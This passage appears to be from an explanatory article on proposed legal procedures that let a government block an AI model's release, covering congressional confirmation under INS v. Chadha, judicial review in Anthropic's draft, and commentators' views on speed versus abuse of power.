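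That mistake may be more likely in the United States, where different parties often control the two houses of Congress. Congress would also have to confirm an order by passing an ordinary law, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that it cannot use a simpler vote to control executive decisions. The president would presumably sign a law confirming the administration's own order, but Congress might not pass one within 28 days. Congress could write a fast procedure with a guaranteed vote in each house into the original law.

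Anthropic's draft would require the minister to go before a judge from the start. The government would have to support its case with an independent evaluator's assessment, and in this example the testers had cleared the model without seeing the intelligence. Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but argues that the government must be able to block a model first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Under the published override, the government can do that but must still defend its decision within weeks.

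Cimino also wrote that the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. Unless Congress changed those powers too, a minister with weak evidence could use them to avoid either the judge or the vote.
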